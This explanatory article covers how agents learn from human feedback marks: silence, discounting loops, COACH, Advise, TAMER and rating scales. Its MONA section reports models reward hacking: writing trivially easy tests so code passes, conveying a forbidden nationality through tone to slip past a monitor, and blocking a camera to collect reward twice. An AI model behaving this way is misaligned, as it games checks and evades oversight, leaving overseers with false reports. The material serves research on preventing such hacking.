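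Suppose a trainer praises 80% of correct actions, punishes 10% of wrong ones and otherwise says nothing. Silence follows 20% of correct actions and 90% of wrong ones. If an action was equally likely to be correct or wrong beforehand, silence raises the probability that it was wrong to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or 82%. If the trainer instead punishes 80% of wrong actions and praises 10% of correct ones, silence makes it 82% likely that the action was correct. Both trainers respond to only 45% of actions, so an agent that ignores silence learns nothing from the other 55%.

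The meaning of silence also depends on what trainers believe about the agent. Zhang and colleagues describe a Pac-Man experiment in which Thomas Cederborg and colleagues told trainers either that the agent would take silence as approval or that it would take silence as disapproval. The agent performed well only if it interpreted silence the way the trainers had been told it would.

MacGlashan and colleagues point out that SABL assumes feedback doesn't depend on the agent's current policy, but trainers, like Cobot's users, often praise a good action less once the agent does it reliably. If an agent has learned that its trainer praises most correct actions, it could take this silence for disapproval and unlearn the action.

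Silence also carries little information when users rarely rate replies. If good and bad replies are equally common, and users rate 6% of the good ones and 2% of the bad ones, an unrated reply is 51% likely to be bad. Inferring what silence means makes sense with an attentive trainer, but with an ordinary thumb button it is probably better to ignore it.

### Adding up future marks

The program can also credit an action for later marks by maximising the discounted return instead of just the next mark. This can go badly wrong when the marks come from humans.

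Imagine a robot two steps from a door, with a trainer who wants it to go through. The trainer presses +1 whenever it steps towards the door and nothing when it steps back. The session ends at the door. With γ = 0.9, walking straight through is worth

1 + 0.9 = 1.9

while stepping forward and back forever is worth

1 + 0 + 0.81 + 0 + 0.656 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.3

A robot that maximises the return will therefore never go through the door, even though each of the trainer's marks was sensible. If the trainer marks each backward step −1, the loop is worth 1 − 0.9 + 0.81 − … = 1 / 1.9, or about 0.53, and going through the door becomes better. Any penalty above about 0.7 is enough. Praising the last step more strongly instead would also work, but the mark would have to be above 4.7. With γ = 1, no final mark would be big enough, because the value of the loop grows without limit.

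A smaller γ solves the problem without changing the trainer's behaviour. In this example, finishing is better than looping whenever γ is below about 0.62. With γ = 0, the robot considers only the next mark, which is +1 for going forward and 0 for going back, so it goes forward both times.

Knox and Stone named this the "positive circuits" problem in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012). They expected it to be common because people give more praise than punishment, as 45 of the 46 trainers in their earlier Tetris and car studies had done. They also noticed that designers of earlier systems had all used unusually small discount factors without remarking on it. Cobot's was 0.7. A prosthetic arm's was 0.99, but its time steps were only 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for only 13% as much as an immediate one.

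To test the idea, Knox and Stone took 19 models of human marks, each learned from one person's training of the simulated car, and used each as the reward for a conventional reinforcement learner. At γ = 1, all 19 cars ended up failing to reach the hilltop within 400 steps, the worst possible score. At γ = 0.99, 18 failed. Yet every car collected more predicted approval at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. The cars often did well at first and got worse as they kept learning, and all five that Knox and Stone watched were going round in loops. As Knox and Stone acknowledged, the experiment was flawed because people had given the original marks to a car that considered only the next mark, and they might have trained a far-sighted car differently.

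In a second experiment, 42 people each trained a robot in a 30-cell maze, with one of five discount factors (γ) set from the start. Success fell steadily as γ rose. The difference between γ = 0 and γ = 1 was statistically significant (p = 0.0006), but the difference between 0 and 0.7 was not (p = 0.44). The trainers tried to adapt. At γ = 0.99 and above, most gave more punishment than praise, and one trainer at 0.9 complained that only the punishment key worked. Even so, 35 of the 42 people, including half of those who mostly punished, gave marks that left at least one loop with a positive total. Asking trainers to be stricter is therefore unreliable.

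A better fix is to change what happens at the goal. In their 2014 paper, Knox and Stone returned the robot to the start each time it reached the goal, and let it count the marks it would collect from there on. In the door example, going through would then bring +1 at every step forever, which is worth 10 at γ = 0.9, compared with 5.3 for the loop. When 107 new trainers taught robots in the maze, the robots did about equally well at every discount factor below 1, with the highest success rate at γ = 0.99.

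The far-sighted robots had also learned more about the task. Of the 19 robots that had mastered the route at γ = 0.99, 18 could reach the goal from all ten cells off the usual path. When the researchers blocked the path, 9 of the 19 found another way, but none of the robots trained with γ below 0.9 did. A robot with γ = 0 learns which move its trainer likes in each cell but not what the moves are for, so the trainer has to micromanage it.

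This success depended on the maze being small enough for the program to update its estimate for every cell about forty times per move. Knox and Stone then tried a planner that concentrated on nearby cells, as an agent in a larger world would have to. It took an average of 272 moves to reach the goal for the first time, compared with 93 before. They suspected that praise was again the cause, because it made familiar cells look attractive while the estimates for unexplored cells stayed at zero.

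These results support using γ = 0 for a simple direct loop, as long as the person giving the marks thinks ahead. An assistant trained to maximise the total thumbs-up in a conversation could be rewarded for asking agreeable questions and putting off finishing the task, much as the robot puts off going through the door.

### One step at a time with far-sighted approval

Long-sighted training carries another risk, even when trainers aren't generous. An agent can use an early action to corrupt how a later one is judged. This is a form of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without serving its purpose. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call it multi-step reward hacking when it takes at least two actions and no single one would be enough. Their proposed remedy is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA.

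In MONA, the reward for taking action a in situation s is

r(s, a) = r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The agent learns only from this number, as if γ were 0. A person can act as the overseer, or a model trained on people's judgements can. The agent can still learn long plans, but only by taking steps that the overseer can see are useful. A direct loop with an attentive user, who marks each action by where it is likely to lead, already comes close to this. Farquhar and colleagues' contribution was to develop the arrangement as a safety measure and test it against ordinary reinforcement learning.

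They did so in three small settings, two of which used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. In the first, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. It earned one reward if the tests were valid and correct, and another if the program passed. Ordinary reinforcement learning gave the test-writing step credit for both rewards, and the model learned to write tests so simple that almost any program would pass. Its measured reward rose, but its programs did badly on better tests it hadn't seen. MONA used the same rewards but credited each step only with its own. With MONA, the model earned a lower measured reward but wrote better programs.

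In the second setting, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then accepted or rejected the application using only the new text. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model stopped mentioning nationality but conveyed it through tone. For example, it described an English applicant more negatively than a Welsh one with identical finances. It scored higher than is possible without using nationality, and its scores dropped sharply when the researchers changed the nationality on the same applications. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as is possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality had no effect on it.

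The third setting was a grid in which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it detects a box going in, so an agent that blocks the camera can push in two boxes and collect the reward twice. Agents that planned over many steps learned to do this, but the one-step agent didn't. When the researchers made the overseer's foresight worse by adding random errors to the approval, the agent needed to plan further ahead to do the task well. Even with large errors, some planning length gave good performance without hacking.

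#### Approval that depends on results

The protection fails if approval depends on what happens after an action. Farquhar and colleagues showed this in the loan setting by replacing the overseer's forecast with a trial run. A fixed copy of the model read each rewritten application and made the decision, and the score for that decision became the approval for the rewriting. The model being trained soon learned to hint at nationality in a way that influenced the copy. The overseer should therefore judge whether a plan looks good before it is carried out. The safest form of approval, in their view, rewards an action only if it would help the overseer complete the task personally. This is also the most restrictive form, and they usually prefer a looser one in which the overseer predicts how useful the action will be to the agent. If the overseer instead waits for the final result and calculates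 approval from it, the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

The same distinction applies to a thumb button. A user can rate a clarifying question when it appears, by predicting whether it will help, or wait for the booking and rate the question by the result. Judging early makes it easier for a pleasant but useless action to win approval. Liang and colleagues therefore proposed showing people simulated outcomes before they judge, to reduce sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. Farquhar and colleagues think it is safer to keep judgements forward-looking and deal with sycophancy in other ways.

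#### Costs and objections

MONA can reduce an agent's performance, because the agent can't easily learn a brilliant strategy if its overseer doesn't recognise the first step as a good one. Farquhar and colleagues' example is the 37th move in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, which baffled top players at first and later proved excellent. They developed MONA for systems whose plans people can't reliably evaluate. They didn't recommend it for the systems of 2025, because they thought the risks were still small and better monitoring would be enough.

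MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take a single action. A flattering reply can earn approval immediately, and in the programming setting the model could still write a program that contained the expected answers to its own tests. Farquhar and colleagues proved that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later situations or rewards. But it still has an incentive to influence the present approval, for instance by persuading a human rater that an action will turn out well. Designers therefore have to make each step small enough for the overseer to judge accurately, which could be difficult with a very capable agent.

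Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that short-sighted training may be of little value, partly because a trained system could learn to plan on its own. Farquhar and colleagues accept a version of this objection. MONA removes the reward for multi-step hacking, but a model that has acquired long-term aims in some other way might still attempt it. Their experiments tested only whether reinforcement learning creates the behaviour, so they can't show whether MONA would remove it from a model that already had it.

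#### A later test with learned approval

The camera experiment used an ideal overseer, whose approval was calculated from a policy that already did the task properly. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, began testing what happens when a program has to learn the approval. For comparison, in data released with the original study, ordinary reinforcement learning hacked the camera in 91.5% of cases, while MONA with ideal approval never did and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath then trained one model to predict whether an action belonged to intended behaviour and another to predict whether it belonged to hacking, and used the difference between their predictions as the approval.

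The best agent trained this way never hacked the camera, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes the low figure to too little training, since this agent had 1,536 steps and the original experiments used about a million. An agent that rarely completes the task has also had little chance to discover the hack. One of the two models was trained to recognise the hack, so the approval penalised it directly. The result gives little evidence about hacks that the overseer can't recognise, which are the ones MONA is meant to prevent.

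## What people mean by a thumb

The direct loop multiplies an update by a mark, whatever the person meant by it. The mark could be a reward, like a treat, that the agent should try to collect as much of as possible. It could be a label of the action as right or wrong. Or it could be a comment on progress, comparing the action with what the agent usually does.

These readings predict different behaviour from the rater, most clearly when an action is mediocre. For example, if the message is "Book a table for Friday", guessing the restaurant is better than refusing to help but worse than asking which one.

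| Reading of the mark | Guess, from an assistant that usually refuses | Guess, from an assistant that usually asks | Question, from an assistant that always asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | A fixed amount | The same amount | The full amount |
| Label | Thumbs-down | Thumbs-down | Thumbs-up |
| Comment on progress | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | Little or nothing |

All three readings assume that the mark is about the action. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) lists other things it could be about, including a mistaken inference about the person's goal, a general preference, and the limits of the help the person will accept. It warns against treating these signals as interchangeable. When a user gives a thumbs-down to a restaurant the assistant guessed, the button records −1 whether the user wanted a takeaway, dislikes sushi or doesn't want an assistant booking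 anything unasked.

### The virtual dog

MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether people mark the same step differently depending on the learner's past behaviour. Earlier researchers had noticed that trainers give less feedback as training goes on. Tiredness could explain that decline, but it is a much less plausible explanation for a switch from praise to scolding.

The researchers recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to train a virtual dog. The dog had to cross a grid to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on any green squares. They told each participant that earlier training had left the dog "bad", "alright" or "good", and showed examples. A bad dog walked straight across the green squares, an alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. After every step, the participant moved a slider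 between −50 and 50. The negative end was labeled with a mild electric shock and scolding, zero with "do nothing", and the positive end with praise and treats.

Each participant saw three walks, all programmed in advance. In the first two, the dog behaved as the researchers had described. In the third, every dog took the alright route, and the researchers compared the marks for its first step.

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean mark | Median mark |
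|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24.0 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18.0 |

People tended to praise the detour when it was an improvement and scold it otherwise. If marks were fixed rewards or labels, the three groups would have given roughly the same mark. Only the "bad" group differed significantly from the other two, so the gap between "alright" and "good" may be due to chance.

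The marks don't fit the idea that people judge only progress either. An alright dog that takes the alright route hasn't changed, so its mark should be close to zero, yet the average mark was lowest in this group. People may mark the step down for being wrong and then give credit for improvement. Or they may have scolded the alright dog harder because they had already seen it make the same mistake twice. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

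The study also tested only a single step in one small grid, with a dog that never responded to its trainer. The researchers told people how good the dog was, which users of a real product seldom know. Answers varied widely, with a standard deviation above 20 points in every group. In the "bad" group the mean was well below the median, because most people praised the improved dog but some scolded it severely. Designers of an algorithm can expect marks to depend on past behaviour on average, but they can't assume this holds for every trainer.

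### Marks as messages

Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, asked whether people use rewards to motivate a learner or to tell it what to do. They tested this with the problem of profitable loops, which Knox and Stone had found in robot training. A trainer who uses rewards to motivate a dog should avoid giving it a net reward for walking in circles, while one who uses them as messages has no reason to add up the total.

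In the first experiment, 39 people rated 24 separate steps, each by a different dog, in a garden where dogs were supposed to follow a path into a house. Of the 39, 36 gave ratings that would let a dog earn a net reward by walking in circles. The researchers counted loops that included punishment only if the participant's own answers implied that a dog would find them worthwhile, so a misunderstanding of the scale can't easily explain the result. The type of reward hardly mattered. In a repeat, 36 of 40 people created such a loop when the scale ran from shocks to biscuits, and 35 of 40 did when it contained only scolding and praise.

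In the next experiments, people watched a single dog improve. Their praise for correct steps along the path shrank over time, which fits the progress reading rather than the label reading. But after seven days of perfect walks in the game, praise still averaged about +0.43 on a scale from −1 to 1. Under the progress reading, it should have fallen to almost nothing, because the dog was no longer improving.

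Finally, people trained dogs controlled by programs that actually learned from their marks. Some programs tried to maximise reward, while others treated the marks as evidence about which route the trainer wanted. In the first version, with 180 participants, both types of dog learned to stay on the path, but only the dogs that treated marks as evidence went into the house consistently. The others lingered on the path collecting praise. Simulated trainers that gave praise mostly for entering the house could teach every program the whole task. The participants didn't do this, and they gave the reward-maximising dogs just as much praise for intermediate steps as they gave the others. The difference in success also appeared when the learner looked like a preschool child instead of a dog.

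*Punishment is organized around principles of communicative inference* similarly reports that people expect a harmless punishment that conveys a message to work as well as a harmful one.

A message isn't necessarily a label on the action, though. Ho and colleagues grouped the participants in the first experiment by their marks. Fifteen rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones, as they would if they were labeling actions. Another 16 rewarded any step onto a path square, even in the wrong direction. They seem to have used praise to mean that the dog was in an acceptable place. A program that treated their marks as labels on moves would learn that walking away from the house was correct.

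### Why a mark can replace the critic

COACH, the algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues built on their dog experiment, takes the progress reading and gives it a mathematical form. It starts from actor-critic methods, which train two things at once. The actor is the policy. The critic learns to estimate V(s), the return to expect from situation s, and after each step it computes an error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

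where r is the reward and s′ is the next situation. Suppose a robot is in a situation worth 2, takes a step that earns nothing and arrives in a situation worth 3. With γ = 0.9, the error is 0 + 2.7 − 2 = 0.7, so the step went 0.7 better than expected. The actor then makes that step more probable, in proportion to the error.

Averaged over everything that could happen next, r + γV(s′) equals Q(s, a), so the average error is the advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s). If a person's mark f already approximates the advantage, there is no need to learn a critic. COACH puts the mark where the error was:

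Δw = α × f × (the rate at which log π(a | s) changes with w)

The direct loop already uses this update. The derivation adds that, for the update to raise the discounted return, the marks have to compare the action's long-term value with that of the agent's usual behaviour, so the trainer is the one who has to look ahead.

The condition doesn't have to hold exactly, because shifting all the marks in a situation by the same amount doesn't change the average update, just as subtracting a baseline doesn't. A trainer can therefore be more lenient in difficult situations than in easy ones, but being lenient towards a favourite action would change what the agent learns.

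#### Praise that turns into scolding

MacGlashan and colleagues use a case with three actions to show that advantage marks reproduce what trainers did with the dog. In the restaurant example, let the true long-term values be −0.6 for declining, 0 for guessing and 0.8 for asking. If the assistant almost always takes one action, V is close to that action's value, and subtracting it from the others gives their advantages:

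| Assistant's usual action | Mark for declining | Mark for guessing | Mark for asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declining | 0 | +0.6 | +1.4 |
| Guessing | −0.6 | 0 | +0.8 |
| Asking | −1.4 | −0.8 | 0 |

A trainer praises a guess from an assistant that usually declines and scolds a guess from one that usually asks. The guess has the same value in both cases, but the trainer holds the second assistant to a higher standard. Praise for asking falls from 1.4 to 0.8 and then to zero as the assistant learns to ask, so the trainer can gradually stop giving feedback. The biggest improvement gets the strongest praise, so the size of the feedback is informative too.

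Thumb buttons record whether an action is better or worse than the policy's average, but not by how much. This is still useful, because the best action is always better than average until the policy chooses it every time, so it keeps getting a thumbs-up and the policy's preference for it keeps rising on average. But the convergence argument for COACH relies on the size of the difference as well as its sign.

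Trainers also can't see the policy's probabilities. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that trainers have to estimate the policy by watching what the agent does. Someone who watches one robot continuously can do this, but a user who sees a single reply from an assistant has little idea how the assistant usually responds, and probably compares the reply with other products or with their own expectations. The progress reading is therefore more plausible for an attentive trainer than for the users of a chat product.

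*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that any training signal measured against a learner's current competence, whether or not it comes from a human trainer, is closer to an advantage than to a fixed reward. It is still unclear whether other training methods become unstable when they treat such signals as rewards.

### Episodic COACH and its guarantees

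A designer usually doesn't know which kind of mark a trainer will give. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) therefore examines whether COACH works with all three kinds. It defines a reward mark as the immediate reward R(s, a), a label as 1 for the trainer's intended action and 0 for any other action, and a progress mark as the exact advantage.

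They found that the original COACH can settle on suboptimal behaviour when the marks are rewards or labels, because it ignores the discount factor. In their example, an agent can go left for a reward of 4 and then 10, or right for an immediate reward of 10. With γ = 0.5, right is better because left is worth only 4 + 5 = 9. Without discounting, left looks better because its rewards add up to 14. Left is actually better only when γ is above 0.6.

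Setting COACH's decay factor λ equal to γ would fix this small example. But the discounted return also counts situations the agent reaches early more heavily than those it reaches late, and λ can't do that. This matters when the policy uses the same weights for different situations and no setting of those weights suits every situation.

Shah and colleagues' alternative, episodic COACH, restarts its trace at the beginning of each attempt at the task and uses

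e ← e + g

Δw = α × γᵗ × f × e

where t counts the steps since the start of the attempt and g is the adjustment that would make the latest action more probable. The trace e doesn't decay, and γᵗ shrinks later marks instead.

They proved that this version converges for all three kinds of mark. For rewards, each mark multiplies a trace containing every action so far, so each action receives credit for its own reward and all later ones, suitably discounted. The average update is therefore the same as in REINFORCE. For labels, they treat the 1s and 0s as rewards. A policy that is always right gets a 1 at every step, and any mistake lowers the total, so the policy with the highest total is the one the trainer wants. For advantages, later marks average zero because the advantages of a policy's own choices always do, so only the immediate mark contributes to the average update. This is also why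 the original COACH should work with advantage marks.

The argument for labels depends on summing the 1s forever, so it holds only if they can continue after the agent finishes the task. If finishing stops them, the agent can still collect more reward by going in loops. Knox and Stone's modified maze avoided this problem by sending the robot back to the start.

The most demanding assumption is that the trainer follows one of the three definitions exactly, for every action in every situation. The people in the dog experiments appeared to mix them. Advantage marks must also change as the policy changes. Even with perfect marks, the proof guarantees only that learning reaches a local optimum, where no small change to the weights would improve the policy, or a saddle point, where the average update is zero although some small change would help. Other researchers have shown that modified policy-gradient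 methods can escape saddle points under mild conditions. A much better policy may still exist far from a local optimum, and the proof gives no useful limit on how long learning takes.

Episodic COACH earned high rewards in a simulated 10-by-10 grid with all three kinds of mark, over ten runs of each. This supports the proofs but doesn't test how well the method works when people mark inconsistently.

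### Counting marks as evidence

In *Policy Shaping*, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013) take the label reading literally. They treat each mark as evidence about whether an action is right and use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that it is. For their method, Advise, the designer must supply one number, the trainer's consistency C, which is the probability that a mark agrees with the correct answer.

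Suppose an action has received p approvals and n disapprovals. If the action is right, the probability of those marks is proportional to Cᵖ(1 − C)ⁿ. If it is wrong, the probability is proportional to (1 − C)ᵖCⁿ. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

P(right) = C^Δ / [C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ]

where Δ = p − n. With a consistency of 0.8 and two more approvals than disapprovals, this is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or 0.94. Only the difference matters, so two approvals with no disapprovals count the same as twelve approvals with ten disapprovals. One further approval raises the probability to 0.98, and one disapproval lowers it to 0.80. A trainer with a consistency of 0.55 would need a lead of fourteen approvals to reach the same 0.94. At 0.5 the marks are no better than coin flips, and the probability never moves.

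When only one action can be right, Advise makes each action's probability proportional to [C / (1 − C)]^Δ. With C = 0.8, the base is 4. If Δ is 2 for asking (two more approvals than disapprovals), 0 for guessing and −1 for declining, their weights are 16, 1 and 0.25, which gives probabilities of 0.93, 0.06 and 0.01.

The formula is equivalent to the direct update rule described earlier, Δh(a) = β × f, which Najar and colleagues used, with β = log[C / (1 − C)]. If every action preference starts at zero and each mark changes only the preference of the judged action, the softmax function produces exactly the formula's probabilities. β can therefore be read as a measure of trust in the trainer. A consistency of 0.8 corresponds to β = 1.39, and β = 1 corresponds to a consistency of 0.73.

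Advise combines people's marks with an ordinary reinforcement learner. It multiplies each action's probability from the marks by its probability from the learner, then rescales the results to sum to 1. If the learner gives guessing, asking and declining probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the marks above change them to 0.18, 0.82 and 0.01. An action with few marks stays close to the learner's own estimate, so the person's influence depends on how much evidence they have given.

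Griffith and colleagues tested Advise in small versions of the games Pac-Man and Frogger, using a simulated trainer. They scored each method on a scale where 0 matches the same learner without feedback and 1 is the best possible. With perfect feedback after every action, Advise scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, compared with 0.58 and 0.16 for the best of three methods that converted feedback into rewards. With feedback on half of the actions and a consistency of 0.8, Advise scored higher than the best of those methods in Frogger (0.22 to 0.09) but lower in Pac-Man (0.13 to 0.25).

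The designer also has to estimate C. When the true value was 0.8, an estimate of 0.55 made Advise behave almost as if there were no feedback. An estimate of 1.0 sped up learning in these games, but Griffith and colleagues warn that overconfidence can lead to a bad policy, especially when feedback is rare.

*Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds on the same formula for crowds of trainers. The logarithm in the formula gives reliable trainers much more weight. A mark from someone with a consistency of 0.9 adds 2.20 to a preference, while a mark from someone with 0.6 adds only 0.41, so one careful trainer can outweigh five careless ones, who would win if all thumbs counted equally.

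Advise's weakness is that it assumes a trainer's mistakes are random and the right answer never changes. Suppose a trainer approves of five guesses while an assistant is learning to stop refusing, then starts to disapprove of guesses because the assistant should now ask instead. Advise treats the early approvals as lasting evidence that guessing is right, so it takes five disapprovals to bring the count back to zero.

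### Thumbs or a scale

A thumb button is simple, but a scale lets people separate an excellent action from an acceptable one. However, people may not use the numbers the same way each time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that judging an item on its own gives the rater no reference point, so the ratings depend heavily on the rater's consistency.

Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023) measured that consistency in *From "Thumbs Up" to "10 out of 10"*. They showed 90 online workers 100 three-second clips of a robot arm trying to press a button, then showed them the same clips again without saying so. Half of the workers marked each clip good or bad, and the other half rated it from 0 to 10.

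| Type of mark | Same mark both times |
|---|---|
| Good or bad | 76.3% |
| 0 to 10, exact match | 25.2% |
| 0 to 10, within one point | 58.2% |
| 0 to 10, within two points | 77.7% |

A person choosing numbers at random would meet the two-point standard only about 40% of the time, compared with 50% for random good-or-bad marks, so the standard is stricter than it may look. The graded marks were therefore noisy in detail but no less informative overall. They also took almost no extra time, and Yu and colleagues found no significant difference in how well the two types correlated with the values that learning algorithms try to estimate, including the advantage.

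The result for good-or-bad marks suggests roughly what value of Griffith's C is realistic. If each mark independently matches the person's settled opinion with probability 0.86, two marks will agree about 76% of the time. This agreement rate measures only whether people agree with themselves, so someone who consistently misunderstood the task would score perfectly.

People's standards also changed, although the robot behaved identically both times. Of the 45 people giving good-or-bad marks, 15 marked the second set significantly differently from the first, as did 27 of the 45 using numbers. More than half of all participants became more generous. A change in a trainer's marks therefore doesn't always reflect a change in the learner, and COACH can't distinguish the cases where it does from those where it doesn't.

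To make better use of the numbers, Yu and colleagues wrote a filter called STEADY. It sorts each person's marks into a favourable and an unfavourable group, according to how that person uses the scale, and gives more weight to marks that are far from the opposite group. They trained a separate robot policy on each participant's marks and scored its performance on the task out of 14. Policies trained on filtered numbers scored 4.22 points higher on average than those trained on good-or-bad marks, and 5.12 points higher than those trained on raw numbers. Raw numbers therefore did slightly worse than good-or-bad marks, and the scale helped only after the filter had adjusted for each person's habits.

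*GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) replaced buttons with continuous ratings. Fifty people hovered a mouse over a window to rate an agent at every moment while it played simple visual games. The program added these ratings to the game's own rewards. Ten minutes of feedback raised the success rate by up to 30% over learning without a person. Continuous ratings can therefore help, but we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gain came from the finer scale.

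Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, reanalysed those ratings and found that the same person often rated similar moments very differently. They suggest that people reward exploration at first and later expect the agent to head for its goal, which fits the progress reading, although lapses of attention would have a similar effect. They assume that a person's standard stays roughly constant for five seconds, so they compare every pair of ratings within each window of ten, making 45 comparisons per window. Ratings that differ by less than 5% of the range count as a tie. When the trainers gave good feedback, a reward model trained on these comparisons worked better than one trained to predict the raw ratings. Combining the models of many trainers made the method work well across the whole group.

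Finer scales can also help when people compare two outputs. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) found that reward models learned better from five levels of preference than from three, and better from three than from two. However, the experiments generated these labels from reference scores, so the results don't reflect the extra inconsistency of people using a finer scale.

The steps on a scale may also be unequal. Yu and colleagues point out that the difference between 5 and 7 can feel different from the difference between 3 and 5. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) learns the boundaries between levels of preference instead of fixing them in advance, and its predictions were within one level of the person's answer about 85% of the time. A product with star ratings could do the same instead of assuming that the step from three stars to four means as much as the step from four to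 five.

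## Predicting approval before acting on it

In the direct loop, the program uses each mark to update the policy, then discards the mark. TAMER, short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement", uses marks to train a separate function that predicts the mark the trainer would give each action. The agent then takes the action with the highest predicted mark.

### One TAMER update

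Let Ĥ(s, a) be the predicted mark for action a in situation s. In the version that Knox and Stone tested, it is a weighted sum of features, like the action preferences earlier. The program repeats four steps:

1. Read the trainer's mark h for the last action.
2. Unless h is 0, calculate the error, h − Ĥ(s, a).
3. Correct each weight by Δw = α × error × x, where x is the weight's feature.
4. Predict the mark for every action available in the new situation and take the action with the highest prediction.

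Several quick presses add up, so a mark can be larger than 1. Suppose a user has often pressed thumbs-up three times for a clarifying question. For "Book a table for Friday", the program predicts +3 for asking, +1.5 for guessing and −1 for declining. The assistant asks, and the user presses thumbs-up only once, so the error is 1 − 3 = −2. The message has two features (it asks for a booking and leaves out details). With a step size of 0.25, both weights for asking fall by 0.5, and the prediction falls from 3 to 2. The assistant will still ask next time, but the user's approval has reduced asking's lead over guessing from 1.5 to 0.5. In the direct loop, the same +1 would have increased that lead.

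In the direct loop, each mark raises or lowers a preference, and these changes accumulate, so a hundred approvals raise it further than ten do. TAMER instead treats each mark as an example of the correct prediction. A hundred marks of +1 leave the prediction at +1 and only make the program's estimate of the trainer's opinion more reliable.

If each press counts separately as +1 or −1 and every action has its own prediction, an approval can't lower a score, because the prediction never rises above 1. But when predictions share weights, they can exceed 1, and an approval can then lower them. For example, if the program has learned a weight of 0.8 for each of two features from messages that had only one of them, it predicts 1.6 for a message with both, and a thumbs-up lowers that prediction toward 1.

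The agent can behave well even if its predictions are inaccurate. Knox and Stone pointed out that after a short training session, the predictions may still be far from the marks the trainer would give, but the agent's choices depend only on which action has the highest prediction.

TAMER also usually chooses actions without random draws. If the trainer keeps punishing an action, its predicted approval eventually drops below that of another action, and the agent tries that one instead. This works only if the trainer knows that something better is possible. If a user is content with guesses and never imagines that the assistant could ask a question, the assistant would never ask one. Knox and Stone accepted that an agent needs some other way of exploring when the trainer doesn't know about an action or its value.

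### Tetris and Mountain Car

Knox and Stone's first test was Tetris, in which a player stacks falling pieces and clears a line by filling it. The agent chose where each piece should land, using 22 features of the board such as the column heights and the number of covered holes. Nine people trained it, four of whom had no background in computer science. Each practised twice, and Knox and Stone reported the third attempt alongside published results for programs that learned from the game's score:

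| Method | Lines per game at game 3 | Best average | Games needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Cross-entropy method | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |

TAMER learned far faster than the other methods but stopped improving at a low level. Most trainers gave up by the end of the fifth game, saying they didn't think they could teach the agent to play any better. In their 2008 paper, Knox and Stone attributed the plateau mainly to the learning method, which corrected the weights after each mark using a constant step size. They also suspected that a weighted sum of these features could rank placements well enough to clear hundreds of thousands of lines but couldn't accurately predict a person's marks.

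The second test was Mountain Car, in which a car in a valley has to rock back and forth to gain enough speed to climb out. Nineteen people each trained an agent for three runs of twenty attempts, with the first run as practice. Knox and Stone compared the results with two versions of Sarsa(λ), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, one tuned to do well over three attempts and the other over twenty. On average, TAMER consistently beat the three-attempt version. It beat the twenty-attempt version for the first five attempts, after which the two were about equal. Agents with the five best trainers beat both versions throughout, while those with the five worst did somewhat worse than the twenty-attempt version. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

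Both experiments support using TAMER to get decent behaviour quickly when mistakes have serious consequences. Neither included a comparison with a direct loop, so they can't show whether the speed came from predicting marks or from having a person who already understood the game.

### Forgetting on the TurtleBot

MacGlashan and colleagues made that comparison in 2017 on a TurtleBot, the small wheeled robot they trained with COACH. It could drive forwards or backwards, turn either way or do nothing. They taught it five behaviours involving a pink ball and a cylinder, and COACH learned each in under two minutes, including time spent checking that it worked.

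TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours: following the ball, keeping a set distance from it, and hiding from it. It failed at the other two. The first was driving back and forth between the ball and the cylinder, which the trainer taught in two halves. While learning about the cylinder, TAMER forgot part of what it had learned about the ball, and the robot drifted off course when it should have gone back. The second was using the ball to lead the robot to the cylinder, which requires one mark to strengthen a long series of actions, whereas TAMER credits only recent ones.

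MacGlashan and colleagues then built a case in which praise consistently made TAMER abandon a correct action. They wanted the robot to stand still whenever it saw the ball and drive forward when it saw only the cylinder. The trainer rewarded standing still near the ball with many rapid button presses, then taught the robot to drive forward with only the cylinder in view. When the robot saw both objects, it correctly stood still, but when the trainer pressed the button once to approve, it drove forward.

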